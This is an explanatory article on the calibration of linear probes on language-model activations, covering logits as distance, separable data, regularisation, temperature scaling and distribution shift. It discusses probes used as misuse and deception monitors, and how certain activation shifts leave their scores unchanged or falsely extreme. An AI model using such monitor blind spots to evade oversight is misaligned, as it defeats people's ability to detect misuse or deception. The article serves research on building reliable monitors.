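# Why linear probes stay confident on inputs far from their training data

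## What a linear probe measures and what its confidence means

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects one concept, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. Researchers use probes to study what a model represents, and developers have begun to use them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra computation. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic.

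That arithmetic produces a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but whether to treat it as one depends on where the number comes from.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

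Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, collect labeled activations in the usual way. They feed the model each short statement in a dataset, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", and record the activation at the final token, the full stop, at a given layer. Each position in this kind of model can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last can combine information from the whole sentence. They label the activation 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Training changes only the probe and leaves the language model frozen, as *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, specifies for its own probes.

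The probe scores an activation x as w·x + b. The weight vector w has one number for each entry of x, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The offset b shifts that sum by a constant. Instead of adding a separate b, Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation from x before multiplying by w, which is equivalent to setting b to minus w times that average.

Logistic regression is the standard way to choose w and b. It assigns each training example a loss of log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the probe's score and y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. A positive example has a loss of about 0.13 if its score is 2 and about 2.13 if its score is −2. An optimiser adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training set.

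This loss treats the score as a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the label is positive. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a logit into a probability:

| Logit | Odds of a positive label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | about 7 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 5 | about 148 to 1 | 0.993 |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 |

Each extra unit of logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the probability cannot exceed 1. Doubling the logit from 5 to 10 therefore raises the probability by less than 0.01, and the probe is said to be saturated in this range. The probe's confidence is the probability of the more likely label, so negative logits mirror positive ones. A logit of −5 gives a probability of 0.007 that the statement is true, and a confidence of 0.993, the same as for a logit of 5.

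### Truth probes, deception probes and what the labels teach

The formula is the same for every concept, but what a probe picks up depends on its labelled examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight published linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and treats this as mainly a comparison of training data.

A truth probe learns from statements labeled true or false. The Paris sentence above, labeled "true", is a typical example. It comes from a collection in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) that covers cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and which of two numbers is larger. Marks and Tegmark wanted simple, undisputed statements that the model very probably gets right.

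A deception probe learns from honest and deceptive responses. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one version on pairs of contrasting instructions and another on short role-play scenarios. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the pairs work. In one example, the instruction "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world" is followed by a response that begins "The blue whale is the...", and the example is labeled "deceptive". The same response after an instruction to be honest is labeled "honest". The researchers supply the response themselves and discard the activations at its last five tokens, so that the probe cannot use the end of the sentence to tell whether the statement is true.

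The label in this second case records which instruction came first. It does not record whether the response is false or, strictly speaking, whether the model deceived anyone. The hope is that the two instructions leave traces in the activations that real honesty and real deception would also leave. Logistic regression cannot test this, because it finds a direction that separates the two groups of activations and can use any difference between them to do so. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer questions over a conversation, similarly warns that a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode.

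The common alternative to logistic regression is the difference-of-means probe, also known as a mass-mean probe, which needs no optimiser. To get w, researchers subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the positive examples. The training set can be tiny. Researchers at Anthropic built such a probe from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes".

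Researchers disagree about whether difference-of-means or logistic regression is the better method. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes transfer to new datasets about as well as logistic regression in larger models, and that their directions have more influence on what the model goes on to write. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried both and kept logistic regression because it did better across different kinds of truth. The methods also differ in how they produce confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Logistic regression adjusts the length of w so that its probabilities fit the training labels. Marks and Tegmark also apply the sigmoid to the difference-of-means score, but nothing in that method adjusts the length of w to fit the labels. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compare the difference-of-means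 score with a cut-off and don't compute a probability.

### Confidence and being right

The probe's confidence depends only on one activation, w, and b, so "the probe is 99% confident" is not a statement about the language model.

A truth probe's confidence can differ from both the probabilities that the language model assigns to possible next tokens and the confidence that the model states in words if a user asks for it. In an example from Marks and Tegmark, LLaMA-2-70B assigns France the highest probability of any country after the words "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Across their negated statements about cities, the log probability that the model assigns to a statement has a correlation of −0.63 with the statement's truth. A truth probe that works on these statements must therefore often give a low score to text that the language model assigns a high probability.

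A probe's confidence is different from the probability that it is right, which is a frequency measured over a set of inputs. Among activations to which the probe gives a confidence of 0.9, the share that carry the label it favours may be nine in ten for one collection of statements and five in ten for another, even with the same weights w, bias b and scores.

A probe is calibrated on a set of inputs when its probabilities match the observed frequencies on those inputs. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates this with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them.

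### Ten invented scores

Suppose a truth probe reads ten statements, five true and five false, and gives these probabilities that each is true:

| Statements | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|
| Five true ones | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 |
| Five false ones | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Here the true statement scores higher in all 25 possible pairings of a true statement with a false one, so the AUROC is 1, a perfect score. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a probe that ranked every pair backwards would get 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 1 if the same ten statements, in the same order, had received probabilities from 0.01 to 0.10.

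To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which it counts as positive. Moustafa and colleagues use the default of 0.5. At that threshold, the invented probe classifies all ten statements as true, so its false positive rate, the share of negative examples above the threshold, is five out of five. A threshold of 0.945 would reduce that rate to zero and still classify every true statement as true, but finding it requires labelled examples like those the probe will be used on. For their deception probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses, unrelated to deception, would score above it. The rate may differ on other data.

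Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares the probabilities themselves with the outcomes. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, all ten statements fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.945 and the probe classifies half of them correctly, so the ECE is 0.445. With twenty bins, the false statements fall in one bin (average confidence 0.92, none right) and the true statements in the next (average confidence 0.97, all right), so the ECE rises to 0.475. Pavlovic lists this dependence on the choice of bins among the measure's known weaknesses. According to *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), work on two-class problems often uses the probability of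 the positive class instead of the confidence. The two versions give the same result here because the probe predicts "true" for every statement.

Under either binning, none of the probe's stated probabilities matches the frequency in its bin, even though the probe ranks the statements perfectly. Conversely, a probe that gave 0.5 to all ten statements would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so it would be useless for telling them apart.

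Lowering the invented probe's offset b by about 2.84 would correct its fault by pushing the five false statements below 0.5 while leaving the five true ones above it. The AUROC would still be 1, so someone who had seen only the AUROC would not know that the offset needed correcting. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes AUROC as measuring how an ideally calibrated version of a classifier would perform, whatever its actual outputs are.

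*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the first would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second 206. The second model overestimated risk, despite its slightly higher AUROC.

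### When the inputs change

All these measures are averages over a set of labelled examples, and they carry over to new inputs to the extent that those inputs resemble the set. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a probe was trained on and the inputs it is later used on. Plain logistic regression can lose its calibration under such a shift even though its weights stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a logistic regression model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients from 18 European and American centres. Its risk estimates were both too high and too extreme for patients in Innsbruck.

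Such shifts are common in practice. Developers tend to train probes on short, tidy texts because those are easy to label, but users want the probes to work on long conversations, code and attempts to evade detection. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail to generalise to long ones. Changing the language model can also shift the activations for the same text. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines monitors that developers trained once and did not retrain when the underlying model changed.

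A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.55 would do limited harm in such cases, since the low confidence would at least be a reason to check it. Some systems use a probe's score to decide which inputs to check again. In one design that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe screens every prompt and passes it to a slower, more expensive language model only if the score falls between two thresholds, so a prompt with an extreme score is never checked again. This saves a great deal of money, and it works as long as the probe can judge the inputs that get extreme scores.

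The formula w·x + b has no term for how familiar an activation is. The probe also has no third label for inputs that fit neither of its two. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a difference-of-means probe gave high-confidence scores to statements that were neither true nor false. A probability of 0.999 corresponds to a logit of about 6.9. For activations like those in the training set, we can check that probability with enough labelled examples by counting how often the probe is right at that score, but this check doesn't show how reliable the same score is for an activation unlike any in the training set.

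## Why the score grows with distance and what sets its slope

### The logit as a distance

A linear probe gives a probability of 0.5 to every activation x for which w·x + b = 0. These activations form the decision boundary, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the activation space. The boundary is a line if activations have two entries, and it has 4,095 dimensions for the 4,096-entry activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary.

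Take an activation x and travel straight to the boundary along the probe direction u = w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Let x₀ be the point of arrival and d the distance covered, with a minus sign if x started on the negative side. Then x = x₀ + d·u, and the logit is

w·x + b = (w·x₀ + b) + d(w·u) = d‖w‖.

The bracketed term is zero because x₀ lies on the boundary, and w·u equals ‖w‖ because u is w divided by its length. So the logit is the signed distance d from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, which is the probe's slope, or the logit gained per unit of distance. The logit can be arbitrarily large because d can be.

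With a slope of 2, an activation five units from the boundary has a logit of 10. At fifty units the logit is 100, and the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ below 1. In double precision, the probability rounds to exactly 1 from about nineteen units onwards.

The distance in this formula is measured from the boundary, not from the training data. An activation can move any distance parallel to the boundary without changing its logit, so the effect of an unfamiliar input on the logit depends on how much of its displacement from the training data lies along w.

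*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to steer language models, which means adding a multiple of a trained probe's direction to an activation to change what the model writes. Adding α units of the direction raises the logit by α‖w‖, so the method can solve for the α that brings the probe's probability to 0.9999 or 0.0001. This worked essentially every time, as follows from the algebra. The median push was between about 4 and 12 units, depending on the dataset, and the longest was 249. Between 17% and 46% of the combinations of layer and prompt, depending on the dataset and the direction of steering, were already past the target and needed no push.

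### Why a probability would have this form

In one standard case, the linear score is exactly right, so using a proper probability instead would not make the probe behave better.

Suppose that positive activations come from a distribution with density p₊(x), and negative ones from a distribution with density p₋(x). By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is positive are the odds before seeing x, multiplied by p₊(x)/p₋(x). In logarithms:

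logit = log p₊(x) − log p₋(x) + log(prior odds).

Now let both distributions be Gaussian, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely a class spreads in each direction. Apart from a constant, the log density of a Gaussian is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Multiplied out, this becomes

−½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + μᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

Only the first term is quadratic in x, and it doesn't contain μ, so it is the same for both classes and cancels when we subtract one log density from the other. This leaves (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, which is a linear probe with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

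Under these assumptions, no other score separates the two classes with a higher AUROC (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026). Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if it has unlimited data. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, but the two directions can still be nearly interchangeable. When *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) substituted one for the other in its main regression on real datasets, the quality of the fit changed by less than 1%. The paper predicts a larger mismatch on tasks where the classes are harder to separate.

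### A ratio of two tiny numbers

In the one-dimensional version, suppose the classes are equally common and both have variance 1, with mean +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The logit is then ½(x + 1)² − ½(x − 1)², which simplifies to 2x, so its magnitude keeps growing as x moves farther from the data.

| x | Density of positive class | Density of negative class | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
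|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.00013 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 20 | 0.999999998 |

At x = 10 both densities are practically zero. The positive class would produce a value that large about once in 10¹⁹ draws, but the negative class is about 500 million times less likely to produce it, and the logit depends only on this ratio. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from each class, assuming it came from one of the two. The size of the densities cancels out, so the result doesn't show whether x plausibly came from either.

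Relaxing that condition slightly shows how much it matters. Suppose a third source, a broad Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, produces only one input in a million. An input at x = 1 has about a 2 in 10 million chance of coming from this source. At x = 10, the third source is about 50 billion times more likely than the other two combined. "Positive" is still 500 million times more likely than "negative" there, but the input almost certainly came from neither class.

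A probability of 0.999999998 at x = 10 is correct if every input comes from one of the two Gaussians. It is also correct under the weaker assumption that the log-odds are linear in x and stay linear as far out as x = 10, because logistic regression doesn't need Gaussian classes. This assumption could hold for a concept where more extreme activations are clearer cases.

The probe's logit keeps rising past x = 5 because we chose a linear function, and the training data rarely constrain it there. A training set with 500 examples per class has less than a 2% chance of containing a positive example above x = 5. A rule that matches the probe up to x = 5 and then lets the logit fall back to zero by x = 10 would have the same loss on nearly every such training set, and held-out examples from the same source would rarely distinguish the two.

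### Other shapes for the classes

Equal variances are a convenient assumption, and one might hope that a more realistic one would remove the problem. It doesn't, at least if the classes are still Gaussian. Keep the positive class as it was and give the negative class a variance of 4. The quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the logit becomes

log 2 + (x + 1)²/8 − (x − 1)²/2.

This is positive only between about −0.24 and 3.57, where it never exceeds 1.4, a probability of 0.80. At x = 10 it is about −25. Points far away on either side are now more likely under the wider class, so the classifier is practically certain that x = 10 is negative, even though it lies well beyond the positive mean. The classifier is just as confident as before, but in the opposite label, and its confidence grows with the square of the distance.

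The score grows with distance because a Gaussian density falls so quickly. A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. If the two classes instead follow Cauchy distributions with centres at +1 and −1 and a scale of 1, the probability of "positive" is 0.83 at x = 1 and only 0.60 at x = 10. A training set would be enough to tell this case from the Gaussian one, because about 6% of Cauchy draws land more than ten units from the centre. Even so, the example shows that confidence far from the data depends on an assumption about tails, and that using a linear logit means making a strong one.

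### When the training data leave the slope undetermined

In the equal-variance example, the correct slope is 2. Logistic regression can find it because the classes overlap, with about 16% of each class on the wrong side of the boundary. A steeper slope increases the loss on those examples, and past some point this increase outweighs the reduction in loss on the rest.

Probes often have no such examples, because an activation has thousands of entries and a probing dataset may have only hundreds of statements. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) includes a short proof that a probe can perfectly separate the training activations if there are no more of them than dimensions and none is a weighted sum of the others. Under these conditions, some w satisfies w·x = y for every example, where y is the label,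 +1 or −1, and this w puts every example on its correct side. The proof works for any labels, including ones assigned by coin flips.

Having more examples than dimensions may not prevent this. In *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) recall Thomas Cover's older result that large datasets with coin-flip labels are almost always separable when there are fewer than two examples per dimension. For 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 8,200 examples. If 90% of the random labels are positive, Candès and Sur's formula for Gaussian inputs raises the limit to about 16,000. The limit is also higher when the labels depend on the inputs, and it rises as that dependence gets stronger. Data for a concept that the language model represents clearly are therefore especially likely to be separable.

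This matches experimental results. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts in an image network, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, but they averaged 81% accuracy on new images. Gao and colleagues report that labelled activations from language models are also often nearly separable.

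On separable data, plain logistic regression has no finite solution. If w and b classify every example correctly, doubling both moves every score further in the right direction and lowers every term of the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero, but it never reaches zero. Candès and Sur state the general rule that a finite solution exists only if the classes overlap.

The slope we end up with depends on the optimiser. With one positive example at x = 1, one negative example at x = −1 and the offset fixed at zero, the average loss at weight w is log(1 + e^(−w)), and its gradient is about −e^(−w) once w is large. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds an amount to w that shrinks exponentially as w grows, so w increases like the logarithm of the number of steps. With a step size of 1, w is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. Between those two points,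 the training loss falls from about 0.001 to 0.000001, and the logit at x = 10 rises from 69 to 138.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this pattern is general. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every separable dataset. Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. It points along the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the greatest possible distance to the nearest training example. If that distance is γ, then ŵ has length 1/γ, and the slope is roughly (log t)/γ. The nearest training examples have logits of about log t, and an activation ten times as far from the boundary has a logit ten times as large.

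The theorem covers a probe without an offset. If we add the offset as an extra weight on a constant entry, the same result holds in the enlarged space, but the limiting boundary is slightly different from the usual maximum-margin one. Other optimisers, such as Adam, which adapts its step size separately for each weight, can settle on a different direction. But the loss has no finite minimum whichever optimiser we use.

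In simulations from *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026), the direction of w came close to the maximum-margin direction early in training, but its length kept growing long afterwards. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary where the probability is 0.5, so it doesn't change accuracy at that threshold. Someone monitoring only accuracy could therefore think training had finished while the probe's confidence was still rising.

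Wu and colleagues show that this damages calibration even on familiar inputs. With Gaussian inputs, noisy labels and at least as many dimensions as examples, gradient descent run without a stopping point ends with a calibration error that stays above a fixed positive amount. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) find a milder effect when examples far outnumber dimensions. Unregularised logistic regression is still overconfident on average, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. Slopes therefore tend to be too steep more generally, and separable data are the extreme case.

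### Regularisation, early stopping and feature scaling

The usual remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss. Making w longer now costs something, so a finite minimum exists. For the training set with two examples, we can solve for the slope directly:

| Penalty λ | Slope | Probability at x = 1 (training example) | Logit at x = 10 | Shortfall from a probability of 1 at x = 10 |
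|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 16.3 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 33.6 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 52.5 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |

In the top row, the penalty of 1 is so strong that the probe is only 60% confident about a training example that it classifies correctly. At ten times the distance, its confidence rises to 98%, because regularisation changes the slope of the score but the score still grows linearly with distance.

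Penalty strength varies widely between papers. Much software asks for an inverse strength C instead of λ, where λ = 1/(Cn) for n training examples. With C fixed, the penalty therefore gets weaker relative to the average loss as the dataset grows. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which probes a small model for misaligned reasoning, uses C = 1. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) has far fewer examples than its 8,192 features and sets C to 0.01 to avoid the runaway solutions described above. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a published truth probe whose released code applies no penalty.

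Researchers can't use accuracy to find the right penalty strength. *Decodability is Not Causality* refitted that truth probe with C at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and with no penalty, and training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, although the features with the largest weights changed. Gao and colleagues tune λ, but they choose the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out examples. Bai and colleagues caution that the best strength for accuracy may differ from the best strength for calibration. According to *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022), a weak penalty makes logistic regression overconfident and a strong one makes it underconfident, so some value in between gives well-calibrated probabilities. But that value is right for inputs like the training data, and the table gives no reason to think any useful λ would also be right at x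 = 10.

Early stopping has a similar effect because it stops w from growing further. Wu and colleagues show that t steps of size η correspond roughly to a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). The ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. With a step size of 0.1, stopping after a thousand steps is loosely comparable to λ = 0.01. Stopping at the right time also restores calibration in their setting, but they use the true weights to choose that time in their proof, and these are unknown in practice.

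Feature scaling also affects the slope, but is easier to overlook. Many probe recipes standardise the activations, subtracting each entry's training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. To apply the probe to raw activations, Gao and colleagues then divide each fitted weight by the same standard deviation. If an entry barely varied in training, with a standard deviation of 0.01, a standardised weight of 0.5 becomes a weight of 50 on the raw entry. If that entry then changes by one unit on a new kind of text, which is a hundred of its training standard deviations, the logit changes by 50.

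The issue remains without standardisation, because the penalty then depends on the units of the activations. If every activation is ten times larger, weights one tenth the size produce the same logits, and the squared penalty on them is a hundred times smaller. In the two-example training set, λ = 0.1 would then act like λ = 0.001, and the slope per original unit would be 5.25 instead of 1.63. Identical settings can therefore produce probes with very different confidence when activations differ in size between layers or models.

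### Scores without a probability scale

The difference-of-means probe is computed without an optimiser, so its slope can't keep growing during training. But the length of its weight vector, w = μ₊ − μ₋, is just the distance between the class means, while a logit also depends on how widely each class spreads around its mean.

In one dimension with means of ±1, the difference of means is 2 whatever the variance. The correct slope is 2 divided by the variance, so the two agree only when the variance is 1. When the variance is 4, the correct slope is 0.5, and a typical positive example at x = 1 should get a probability of 0.62. Passing the difference-of-means score through the sigmoid gives 0.88 instead.

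Changing the units makes the mismatch much worse. Multiplying all activations in the original example by ten gives means of ±10 and a variance of 100. The classes overlap exactly as much as before, so a typical positive example, at the class mean of x = 10, should still have a logit of 2. Its difference-of-means score is instead 20 × 10 = 200, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of almost exactly 1.

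Marks and Tegmark also use a version that multiplies the mean difference by Σ⁻¹. This is the Gaussian formula from earlier, so it has the correct slope and direction when the classes have equal covariances. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the plain difference of means has the correct direction only if the classes also spread equally in all directions. But Σ must be estimated, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. Researchers then have to modify it, for instance by adding a small constant along its diagonal, and the size of that constant affects the slope much as λ does.

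A simpler solution is to keep the score s and fit a scale for it afterwards. Platt scaling does this by fitting a logistic regression with s as its only input. It computes σ(as + c), where σ is the sigmoid, and chooses a and c to minimise the logistic loss on labelled examples that were not used to train the probe. It can also make probes that already produce probabilities much better calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes on answers to medical questions in 16 combinations of language model and writing style. The probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones well, but their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced the average to 0.135, though 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05, the paper's standard for good calibration.

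### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with one adjustable number, the temperature T. It divides every logit by T before applying the sigmoid. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* after finding that it corrected neural networks' overconfidence surprisingly well on most of their datasets. It never changes which label is more likely, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

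For a linear probe, dividing the logit by T is the same as dividing w and b by T. The boundary stays where it is and the slope becomes ‖w‖/T. Here is a probe with a slope of 2 before and after scaling with T = 4:

| Distance from boundary | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 40 | practically 1 | 10 | 0.99995 |
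| 100 | 200 | practically 1 | 50 | practically 1 |

An activation now has to be four times as far from the decision boundary to reach the same confidence. This may be a useful improvement at five units, but it makes no practical difference at a hundred.

No single T gives sensible probabilities at both one unit and 100 units from the boundary, because the logit at 100 units is always 100 times the logit at one unit. To bring the probability at 100 units down to 0.9, the logit there must be about 2.2, which requires a T of about 91. An activation one unit from the boundary would then get a probability of 0.505, so the probe's probabilities would be almost uninformative for the inputs it was trained on.

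The usual way of choosing T wouldn't lead to such a large value either. Developers fit T on a calibration set, which Guo and colleagues assume comes from the same distribution as the training data and the later inputs. If the set contains only familiar examples, the fitted T gives the slope that suits those examples.

Fitting T can even make the probe more confident. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the probe classifies every calibration example correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which makes the slope steeper without limit. This is the separable case again, now with only one parameter. The risk is realistic for truth probes, especially when the calibration set is small, because they can be close to perfect on simple statements about cities. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1 so that scaling can never make a classifier more confident than it was.

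Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, plot the effect of temperature scaling on a neural network for a toy problem with two classes. They fitted the temperature by Guo and colleagues' method. Far from the training points, the scaled network was still overconfident, but averaging over many plausible sets of weights lowered its confidence.

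## Which changes in the activations move the score

A probe's logit depends on how far the activations are from the decision boundary, not from the training data. The probe therefore gets more confident on less familiar inputs only when the activations move farther from the boundary.

### The part of a shift that counts

Suppose that a new topic or format moves an activation from x to x + δ. We can split the displacement δ into a part along the probe direction u and a remainder r at right angles to it:

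δ = a·u + r, where a = u·δ.

Any change δ in the activations is the sum of au and r, where u is the unit vector along the probe's weight vector w and r is perpendicular to u. Since w·r is zero, the logit changes by w·δ = a‖w‖, however long r is. If the activations have 4,096 entries, r can point anywhere in a 4,095-dimensional space, and only the one remaining dimension affects the logit.

A shift in a random direction changes the score little, because little of it lies along u. Suppose u is the first of the 4,096 coordinate axes. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and all the axes are alike, so each square averages 1/4,096. The first entry therefore has a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026), a study of probes on video-language models, gives the same figure for the cosine between two unrelated directions.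 A random shift of length 64 moves an activation about 1 unit along u, in either direction.

The table compares shifts of length 64 for a probe with a slope of 2. Each activation starts on the boundary and moves towards the positive side.

| Shift | Angle to u | Movement along u | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to u | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random, typical size | about 89° | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
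| Slightly aligned with u | 84° | 6.4 | 12.8 | 0.999997 |
| Along u | 0° | 64 | 128 | practically 1 |

Suppose that the training activations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A training activation then typically lies 64 units from their mean, and this distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A random shift of 64 units is nearly at right angles to the line from the mean to the activation, so it moves the activation to about √(64² + 64²), or 90.5, units from the mean. That is more than 35 of these smaller standard deviations beyond the typical distance, and no training activation would be anywhere near as far out. Along u, however, the activation has moved by only 1 unit, which is one standard deviation in that direction, so its score looks ordinary. Real activations spread more in some directions than in others, so the numbers would differ, but the argument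 still holds.

This is a different problem from saturation. A saturated probe gives an input that resembles neither class a score near 0 or 1, so someone who distrusts extreme scores would catch it. They would miss an equally strange input here, because the probe gives it the same 0.7 or 0.9 that it gives to typical training examples.

Some changes in the activations don't affect the logit. For each training example, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is a multiple of that example's activation. So if gradient descent starts from w = 0, w stays a weighted sum of training activations, with or without an L2 penalty. A difference-of-means vector is also such a sum. In either case, a displacement at right angles to every training activation doesn't change the logit. With 500 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, such displacements span at least 3,596 dimensions. If a new kind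 of text activates something in the language model that the training texts never did, the probe may well not respond to it.

Random shifts also raise confidence if they are long enough. A random shift moves the activation along u by about one sixty-fourth of the shift's length, so a shift of length 640 typically changes the logit by 20. Confidence eventually grows with distance if an activation keeps moving in a fixed direction, unless that direction is exactly perpendicular to w, but this rule poorly predicts what happens at the distances that real inputs cover.

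Distance from the training data is also a poor predictor of whether a probe will fail. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained truth probes on formal exam questions from one medical dataset, MedQA, and tested them on other collections. By surface features of the text, the most distant collection was 84 questions that members of the public had posted on a forum. On these questions, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger language models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller ones. On MedMCQA, another set of exam questions that was closer to the training text, the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60 across all four models. This evidence is indirect because the distances are between texts, not activations.

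### Why real shifts are not random

A change of topic shifts all the activations by roughly the same amount in the same direction, and this shared shift can have a large component along w.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe this with a simple model of how Llama-3-8B and similar models represent factual statements. In slightly reduced form, it is

activation ≈ μ + τt.

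Here μ is the mean activation of all statements on a topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and t points from false to true. (The full model splits t into two vectors, because part of it reverses on negated statements.) A probe's score is then

w·x + b ≈ (w·μ + b) + τ(w·t).

The term in brackets is the same for every statement on the topic, true or false. Training sets b so that this term is near zero for the training topics, but a new topic has a different μ. μ can vary a lot because the two main truth-related directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

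A probe can come to depend on the topic of its training statements. Suppose that every training statement is about cities, and that all of their activations have the value 5 on a feature that reflects this topic. If w puts a weight of 0.4 on the feature, it adds 2 to every logit. An offset that is lower by 2 cancels this, so the probe's outputs on the training set are the same as if the feature had no weight. On statements about chemistry, where the feature might be 0, the weight adds nothing but the offset is still lower by 2, so every logit is 2 too low.

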